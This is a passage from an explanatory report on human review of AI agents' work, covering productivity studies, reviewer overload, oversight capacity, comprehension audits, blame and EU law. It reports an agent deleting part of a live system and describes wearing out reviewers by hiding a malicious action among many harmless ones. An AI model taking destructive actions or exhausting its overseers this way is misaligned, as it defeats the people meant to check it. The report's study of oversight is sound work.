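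These estimates may be too pessimistic, because they count a result as a failure unless an expert preferred it to a professional's. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work again, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic. The review times also come from experts who were comparing several versions of the same work, which may take longer than checking one. Lijo calculates that the speed-up could be between 1.12 and 3.56 times, depending on how much of the rejected work is easy to fix. Even an instant, perfect model could not make this process more than 3.7 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing.

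The assumption of perfect review is too optimistic. Two experts who compared the same pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time, though some disagreements were presumably about taste. If reviewers caught only 80% of the results that needed redoing, the estimated speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.30 times, but about 12% of tasks would end with substandard work. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that their analysis excludes the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

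The cost analysis has not kept up with improvements in the models. A *GDPval* poster for a 2026 conference reports that the top model's work matched or beat the experts' about 74% of the time, but the conference version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues kept the old review times and speed estimates. If every tie counts as acceptable and nothing else changes, a 74% success rate would give a speed-up of about 1.85 times. Review times may also have changed, since newer models' work contains fewer errors but the remaining ones may be harder to find. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes report from October 2026.

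### Trials with software developers

GDPval estimated how long a process would take, whereas the research group METR timed people at work. In METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They also misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, which suggests that people's estimates of the time they save are unreliable.

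That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) reported a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

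METR considers this very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, which it thinks was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some potential participants refused to join, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse.

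Neither trial shows how much of the time went on checking. The closest measure in the first trial is the time developers spent fixing their work after someone else had reviewed it. Lijo, who reanalysed the data, found that this averaged 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, he could only narrow the share of tasks on which AI helped to between 3% and 82%. In the follow-up, some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long either task took.

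### More code, but fewer extra releases

Time saved on one person's task may not lead to much more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by only 30%.

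Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which software passes through stages, from lines of code to commits, pull requests and releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs. If the elasticity were zero, a stage would need them in fixed proportions, and if it were above one, plentiful code could largely make up for scarce human work. By their estimates, if the work done at a stage stayed the same, unlimited output from the previous stage would raise that stage's output by only about 59%.

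Demirer and colleagues assume that an agent's output is useless until somebody reviews it, but they did not measure how long review took. Review is one kind of human work in their model. Developers also have to combine changes, make design decisions and choose when to publish, and the data cannot separate these jobs from review.

The headline figures also exaggerate the gap that review could explain. The 180% includes commits by agents that work alone, but the 30% excludes their releases because the researchers could not isolate the agents' effect on releases. For the other tools, commits rose by about 145%, pull requests by about 77% and releases by about 30%. The researchers counted pull requests when developers opened them, before anyone decided whether to merge them, so colleagues' reviews cannot explain the drop from 145% to 77%. Developers' checks of their own code might. Colleagues'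 reviews could explain some of the drop from 77% to 30%, but so could the other work that goes into a release.

Factors other than review also limit the value of extra software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the app stores they examined, but total use of new apps did not. They suggest that the extra apps may be of low quality, or that people need time to find them.

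### Will checking stay expensive?

Three business-school researchers, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, expect checking to become the main limit on what AI can contribute to the economy. Murray describes their model in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as AI improves, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. Companies can then produce far more work than they can afford to check. Competition pushes them to use the unchecked work anyway, and hidden errors accumulate. The researchers call the result a "hollow" economy, in which output surges but its quality and usefulness do not keep pace.

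In their model, automation can also make good checkers scarcer. People learn to judge work partly by doing it in junior jobs, which AI is starting to take over. Murray reports their evidence that employment has fallen by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That figure does not measure how many of them would have become good reviewers, but the concern fits the experiment in which programmers who used AI learned less about debugging.

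The model's main weakness is its assumption that checking will stay expensive. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, describes the time a human needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". Biology may limit how fast people read, but software tests and formal proofs can greatly reduce how much they have to read. Catalini himself recommends investing in tools that monitor AI's output and using AI to train experts faster, which would make little sense if the cost could not fall. The model works better as a warning about what could happen if companies don't make those investments.

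More reliable agents need less checking. In a simple model by Lijo, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to fix it, and ten hours to deal with one that gets through. The reviewer minimizes total time by checking each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, less than a minute if 1% do, and not at all if fewer than 0.85% do. Until the error rate falls below that level, a better agent saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error, because the reviewer checks less.

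But somebody has to establish that the error rate is low enough. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85%, a company would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Such checking can save money. In Lijo's own experiment, one small AI model made no errors in 140 financial briefs, so having a larger model review its work was a waste. The pair cost 2.2 times as much as the larger model alone. Lijo knew the review was unnecessary only because he had checked the briefs.

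The evidence for the model by Catalini and colleagues is also one-sided. Murray reports that they cite a rise in AI scores on one coding test from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. This shows that AI became better at producing code, but not how the cost of checking that code changed. To test the model, researchers would need to measure review times and the share of errors reviewers catch on similar work over several years.

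A paper on policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), argues that the problem is logical as well as economic. Checking a narrow tool can be practical, because an officer only has to decide whether its output makes sense in context. But when a general-purpose system does the analysis itself, the paper argues, verifying it properly means redoing it. In the formula, *R* would then be about as large as *H*, and delegation could save time only if people relaxed their oversight.

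This claim is too strong as a general rule, since experts in the GDPval study could review a task in about a quarter of the time it would have taken them to do it. It is more convincing when the main danger is an omission, such as a summary of a long case file that might leave out an important witness.

### Who pays for the checking

The user spends their own time on the review, but other people often bear part of the loss from a missed error. In the earlier example, a one-hour review reduced the total time from 6 hours to 3.16 if each missed error wasted 20 hours. But if the user bears less than about 41% of that loss, skipping the review saves them time. Skipping reviews can therefore make each employee look more productive while the company as a whole loses.

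The same problem can arise between companies and the public. MIT Sloan warns in a press release that firms can keep the gains from unverified agents while spreading the risk across society. Legal liability could make firms pay some of the cost.

Checking takes up colleagues' time when they review work that somebody else delegated to an agent. An employee who gives an agent a four-hour task and sends the result straight to a senior colleague saves four hours but may use an hour of the colleague's time. The team still gains if the work is good and the colleague's time is no more valuable than the employee's. But the colleague may also have to catch mistakes that the employee would have noticed while doing the work, so the review can take longer than it used to.

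Most of the additional code seems to come from developers who already wrote a lot of it. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter and 62% among the most active. But the least active had been making less than one commit a week and the most active about 21, so the increase was roughly one commit a week for the least active and 13 for the most active. Because activity is not the same as skill, these figures are only indirect evidence about whether inexperienced developers cause most of the extra work.

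Maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, may have to check work they never asked for. When a change took four hours to write, contributors had a reason to send only those that seemed worthwhile. With an agent, a contributor can propose a change in minutes, but the maintainer may still need an hour to judge it. In an extreme example, a maintainer, a student and another member of the public spent their own time checking the harmful contribution made by an agent in a test by AISI, a government body. There is little good research on how many hours maintainers lose this way. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of pull requests merged on GitHub has grown much faster since early 2025, but that count leaves out rejected proposals, which may also take time to review.

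If nobody checks the work, the people who use it are left to deal with the mistakes. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it unchecked after six minutes. The second analyst seems to have saved an extra 28 minutes, but whoever relies on the brief may spend much longer finding and correcting the mistakes, or may never find them.

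An experiment with management consultants suggests that this happens in practice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave them a business problem chosen because GPT-4, then a leading model, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They may have trusted the model too much, or had little reason to check its work because the experiment had no real client. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix, and doubts that many clients would accept that tradeoff.

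## What happens when agents produce more than people can review?

When agents produce more than people can review, people review a smaller share of the work and often comment less on what they do review. In the best-documented case, a software company's pull requests tripled in about a year while its pool of reviewers grew by half. By the end, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review, and software did much of the checking. The company's rough measures of quality did not get worse.

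### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company shared records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

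The company's average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

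| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though they reviewed a smaller share of the total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. On the figures above, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Silent approvals, in which the reviewer approves a change without writing anything, rose from 50 to about 146, and pull requests with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

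A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add. But a shortage of reviewers' time explains silent approvals better than the more reassuring possibility that AI-written changes are simply easier to approve. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

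The company's overall merge times recovered because more changes skipped close review, which stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

### Why didn't reverts rise?

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. They should have become more common if weaker review had let through many more faulty changes. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after an AI-written change, but they also opened more new features by a similar margin, which suggests they were busier in general.

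This result weakens the case that human review is indispensable, because the company lost much of it with no visible harm. But it does little to support handing review to software, because He and colleagues did not measure what the AI reviewers caught. Reverts could also have stayed flat because the AI wrote better code, because people skipped mostly safe changes, or because human reviewers had never caught many serious faults.

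The share of pull requests that get merged barely changed, but this doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because lenient reviewers can keep the share high regardless of the code's quality.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen later, but they include only the faults that somebody notices and chooses to undo. Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that works but is hard to modify may never be reverted. The company's use of AI also rose most steeply after November 2025, which left only about five months for slow problems to appear. Even if a smaller share of pull requests is reverted, the number of reverts can rise. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and their reverts by 1.4.

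They conclude only that there is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they cannot rule out a gradual one. The company was also unusually well suited to adopting AI, with unlimited access to the tools and many new repositories.

### Review in open-source projects

Pull requests are outpacing reviewers at many organisations, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), but human review remains common in some places. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. Excluding the busiest accounts, people reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests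 with detectable AI involvement.

That gap disappears when each repository is weighted by its number of core contributors instead of its number of pull requests. With that weighting, both rates were about 78% in June 2026. This is probably because a few projects merge a lot of AI-written code with little review, while most contributors work on projects that treat AI-written code like any other.

Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that each had at least 300 merged pull requests in a single quarter. The share of these accounts' merged pull requests that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to about 20% in June 2026. The rate fell less, to around 40%, in repositories that were active throughout the study. The researchers chose the accounts by volume alone and did not check how much of the code AI wrote, so a "fleet operator" may not be someone running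 many agents, as the name suggests.

By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen, to 46% of the early 2024 rate for code without detected AI and 36% for code with it. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention, but much of the fall comes from larger pull requests. Their monthly figures imply that comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026. If AI uses more lines to do the same job, comments per line can fall without reviewers paying less attention.

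Some projects have become stricter about reviewing agents' code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at repositories that received pull requests from agents. The share that merged all of these requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Human review can therefore recover even as agents become more common, although repositories that reviewed only some of the agents' changes count towards this recovery.

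Open-source projects may have held up better because they were under less pressure. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, though the true share could be higher because many tools leave none. Maintainers can also reject contributions, whereas the company's engineers had a target that rewarded merging code.

### AI developers who no longer read the code

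The companies that build AI agents are under more pressure than most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint there. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so its researchers could not have watched all of that work even if they had done nothing else.

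Some OpenAI researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as adding, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon" and says staff have little choice but to have one copy of the Astra model read what another has produced. Roon says people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

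Some teams deliberately let agents produce more than people can review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a product without writing any code by hand. A secondhand account on MarketNews adds that no human reviewed the code before the team merged it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a ladder of AI adoption and puts Anthropic on the third step, where people intervene only for exceptions. On the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude starts most of them.

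These statements come from individuals, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support their own proposal. In OpenAI's data, researchers still steer their agents, intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. But a researcher can intervene without having read any of the code, for example because an experiment crashed. Bodkin and colleagues point out that no leading AI company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce.

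### How asking more often can catch less

Reviewers can run out of attention as well as time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that each request for approval uses up some of the attention available for the next, so a system that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks selectively. The share of dangerous actions that review stops is

share flagged for review × share of flagged dangers the reviewer catches

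In a hypothetical example, one system flags 80% of dangerous actions and shows its user five prompts a day. The user reads them carefully and catches 60% of the dangerous actions among them, so review stops 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of all dangerous actions. A second system flags every action, which means 300 prompts a day, and its tired user catches only 5% of the dangerous ones. The second system would be safer than the first only if its user caught more than 48% of the dangerous actions among those 300 prompts.

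Turan simulates this with a reviewer whose chance of catching a danger after *n* prompts is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 prompts. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20% at 65 prompts, where it stays.

The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. An AI model scored how risky each action was, and Turan varied how high the score had to be for an action to go to the reviewer.

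| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Under this model, an attacker could also hide one malicious action among many harmless ones, so that the reviewer is worn out before reaching it. With a capacity of 25 and a system that flags 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the system flags only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. Flagging fewer routine actions delays the attack but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can send more harmless actions.

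Turan presents fatigue as an assumption of the model, not a finding. The empirical evidence is mixed. Anthropic's testers had a lower catch rate late in their sessions, which is consistent with fatigue. Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18, but both numbers may have been too small to tire anyone.

Selective prompting also depends on software that can identify which actions need review. On Turan's deliberately difficult examples, the AI model could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging almost every safe one. The correct labels were also uncertain, since an AI model that labeled the actions in the role of three different reviewers produced only moderate agreement among them (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A company that reduced its prompts with a poor filter would tire its reviewers less, but they would never see the dangerous actions that the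 filter missed.

### Skim, sample, automate or slow down

An organisation with more work than its reviewers can handle has four basic options. It can review everything quickly, review only some of it, hand review to software, or accept less work.

Suppose a team has 75 hours a week to review 300 pull requests, 15 of which contain a serious fault. As in the earlier example, an hour's review catches 80% of faults and a 15-minute skim catches 30%. In the table, the riskiest quarter of the changes contains 60% of the faults, and software would catch half of them. All these rates are illustrative.

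| Response | Changes handled | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 300 | 10.5 |
| Review a random quarter closely | 300 | 12 |
| Review the riskiest quarter closely | 300 | 7.8 |
| Let software review everything | 300 | 7.5 |
| Accept only 75 changes and review them closely | 75 | 0.75 |

Nobody has to decide to skim, which may be why skimming is common. It beats random sampling here because a skim catches more than a quarter as many faults as a close review. But every change still gets a human approval, so managers may not notice how little those approvals mean. The company's silent approvals may be an example.

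Random sampling catches the fewest faults in this example, but it gives the team a fair estimate of how many faults there are. Reviewing the riskiest changes catches more, if people can recognise them. Open-source projects already seem to do this. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. A bad test can let later mistakes through, though tests look safe to skip because they don't run in the finished product.

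The leading AI companies have chosen to automate review. In Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, OpenAI staff describe building an AI reviewer because people had too much code to review. Anthropic runs one on every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Whether this is a good choice depends on how accurate such reviewers are. Automated review also leaves open whether anyone at the company still understands the code.

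Slowing down lets the fewest faults through, but in the example it leaves 225 changes unused each week, about 214 of them sound. *the final bottleneck*, a programmer's essay, cites Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't already trust. Turning work away is easier for a volunteer project than for a company that has promised to double its output. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much and how thoroughly people review alongside any output target, and decide in advance which changes can go without human review.

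### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test directly whether reviewers understood the work, which a count of reviews cannot show. In an audit, the people responsible for a piece of work have to explain it to an independent expert. They designed the audits for companies that use AI to develop more powerful AI, where a mistake nobody understands could end up in the next model.

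The auditor first studies a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The team is then called at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions. They need only be familiar with the results, and they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers don't know.

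In a fictional example from the proposal, an audit finds a problem that ordinary review missed. A team has built a system that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best resulting model for other teams to use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every pull request. The auditor asks what happens when a run stops early, and the team lead says that the system excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones on tests it never took, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, and the system cannot promote more models until the team has fixed the problem and can explain the code.

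Auditors would need to examine only a sample of the work. If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. When only 5% would fail, a 90% chance takes 45 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding one badly understood component. Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors pick work that looks risky, for example because a team's output has tripled while its review comments have become sparser.

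A pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. Few outsiders have the necessary expertise, and those who do may depend on the company for access or income.

Engineers can also understand their work and still make mistakes. In a second fictional example, an engineer passes the audit despite a flawed analysis, because she can explain what she did and recognises the weakness when the auditor points it out. People who think software reviews code better than humans might ask why a company should pay for understanding that doesn't prevent errors. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself, so people need to understand a system well enough to know when to stop it. This precaution is reasonable for work on powerful AI but harder to justify for an ordinary business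 application.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues admit that even a pilot might not settle whether the audits work, because a low failure rate could mean either that staff understand their work or that auditors are asking the wrong questions.

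## Who is responsible when the reviewer misses something?

The reviewer usually shares responsibility for a missed error with others, including the employer who set the workload and the company that designed the system. The reviewer may still take most of the blame, because they made the last human decision before the harm. Some critics suspect that reviewers are there partly to take the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

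Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the damage and protects the technology's reputation. Elish also calls such people "liability sponges" because, as MIT Technology Review explains, they soak up legal and moral responsibility however small their part in the accident. She thinks this can happen unintentionally or by design. Her paper is about how the public assigns blame, and she leaves legal liability to others.

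The paper opens with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles an hour, it was then about 110 metres away. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the driver to do so. Investigators had earlier found that the aim was to reduce "erratic behavior", according to Meyer (2019). Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before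 the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash would happen eventually.

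The case fits Elish's idea only in part, because Vasquez had some control and failed to use it. The NTSB found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a different phone. But the NTSB also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little about their complacency. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a route it had already completed once, and people's attention lapses during this kind of work, so Uber could have foreseen that a driver would eventually look away. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona, but only Vasquez got a criminal record.

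### How the software can be blameless on paper

Elish describes how safety rules can push blame towards the operator. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They mishandled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Under the US certification standards that Elish cites, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, by those standards only the pilot can have failed.

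Permission prompts could have the same effect. If an agent asks before it runs a command and the user agrees, the software has worked as designed, even if the user had no way to tell what the command would do. Passi and Singh argue that the promise in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that the user is "always in control" presents the user as responsible, and warn that users of agents could become moral crumple zones. The promise is marketing rather than a liability clause, and a prompt does give users some control. Still, Elish points out that people may not use their legal rights if they believe an accident was their fault. Being told that they were in control could encourage that belief.

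Amazon's response to an outage in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to separate the user's error from the agent's. The Financial Times reported that the company's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and recreated part of a live system, which interrupted a cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error because an engineer had broader permissions than intended. Both accounts can be true, because the engineer's permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete.

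Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display had indicated that the dose had not been delivered, so some technicians gave it again. The manufacturer got most of the blame. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and partly because months of investigation came before the publicity. The user of an AI agent is in a weaker position than those technicians, because the log will record that the user saw and approved the command.

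### Does a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee software used in government decisions. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, while others require that officials be able to overrule the software or that their involvement be "meaningful", which none of the policies defines.

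Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight that these policies ask of them, so the policies do not prevent the harm. Green also argues that the policies can cause harm by making governments and the public feel safer about using flawed software. An agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate algorithm can say that an official always makes the final decision, and can blame that official if something goes wrong. In Green's example from Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a faulty face recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

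He would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before it adopts an algorithm, it would have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

The first step of the argument is well supported, and later experiments with AI agents have mostly strengthened it. The second step is harder to establish because a survey of policies can show what they require, but not how many agencies would have given up a bad algorithm if they couldn't promise human oversight. Some might have used it with no oversight. Green's proposal suits a government buying software to make decisions about benefits or policing, but it would be a heavy burden for a programmer who wants an agent to tidy a repository.

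### Do accountable people check more carefully?

The best reason to hold reviewers responsible is that it may make them better at reviewing. If nobody were held responsible for a missed error, reviewers would have even less reason to spend an hour looking for one.

Psychologists including Mosier and Skitka tested this in the 1990s with pilots of highly automated aircraft. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could miss a problem because the automation did not report it, or follow the automation when it was wrong. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this does not show that the feeling caused the checking.

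A later experiment with students found a clearer effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of both kinds than students accountable for something else, such as speed, or for nothing. Pilots already answer for their passengers' safety, which may be why telling them so again made no difference. Wilkins points out in a thesis at Arizona State University that there is still little research on how accountability works between people and automation.

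If the student result holds for reviewers of agents, it matters what their employer holds them accountable for. An engineer who must double the number of merged pull requests is accountable for speed, even if the company's policy requires careful review. The survey of developers working on safety-critical systems suggested that high stakes alone may not be enough to ensure careful review.

Accountability can also make a reviewer too cautious. If an employer punishes missed errors but never needless refusals, the reviewer is safest refusing anything unfamiliar. Accountability does not help when the reviewer cannot see the error.

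The other argument for accountability is that somebody has to answer to the people affected. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because society cannot hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice. As with the moral case for review, the person who answers need not be the one who clicked "approve".

The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives the example of software that sorts students' requests for support, drafts replies and passes them to a member of staff for approval. A student whose request went to the wrong service needs a way to challenge the decision and a person with the power to correct it. Knowing that somebody approved the mistake is little help to the student. An employee with a queue of cases may have neither the information nor the power to correct the mistake, but the university could provide both.

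### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions giving overseers enough time to review, although "support" could cover it. The rules don't cover most everyday uses of agents, such as ordinary programming.

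The Act originally scheduled most of these duties to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Articles 14 and 26 do not set a minimum catch rate or require companies to measure their own. A company could train its staff about automation bias and still not know how many errors the staff catch. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes oversight works without offering evidence or clearly defining what it requires, which leaves standards bodies to decide what counts as oversight.

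Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from making decisions with serious effects on people, such as refusing a loan, by automated means alone. Where an exception based on a contract or consent allows such decisions, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Organisations can't avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves everything. According to EU regulators' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Similarly, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it lacked "meaningful human involvement".

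In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides. The ruling comes closer to testing oversight than the AI Act does, because it depends on how much the software influenced the outcome. But a reviewer can have real influence over decisions and still miss most errors.

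Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that both EU laws treat human involvement too simply. They compare three ways to use a route planner. A driver can accept or reject a single route, choose from several, or work with the software throughout, setting preferences and revising the plan. The third gives the driver the most influence and makes the result easier to explain, but it also makes it harder to tell whose choice led to a bad route. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. A long session in which a user corrects an agent every few minutes would raise the same problem.

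They also sort the failures of human oversight into five groups, only one of which concerns the reviewer's own failings, such as fatigue or a lack of courage. The other four are faults in the machine, the workflow, the interface, and the surrounding rules or expectations. A law that deals only with the reviewer would therefore miss many of the causes.

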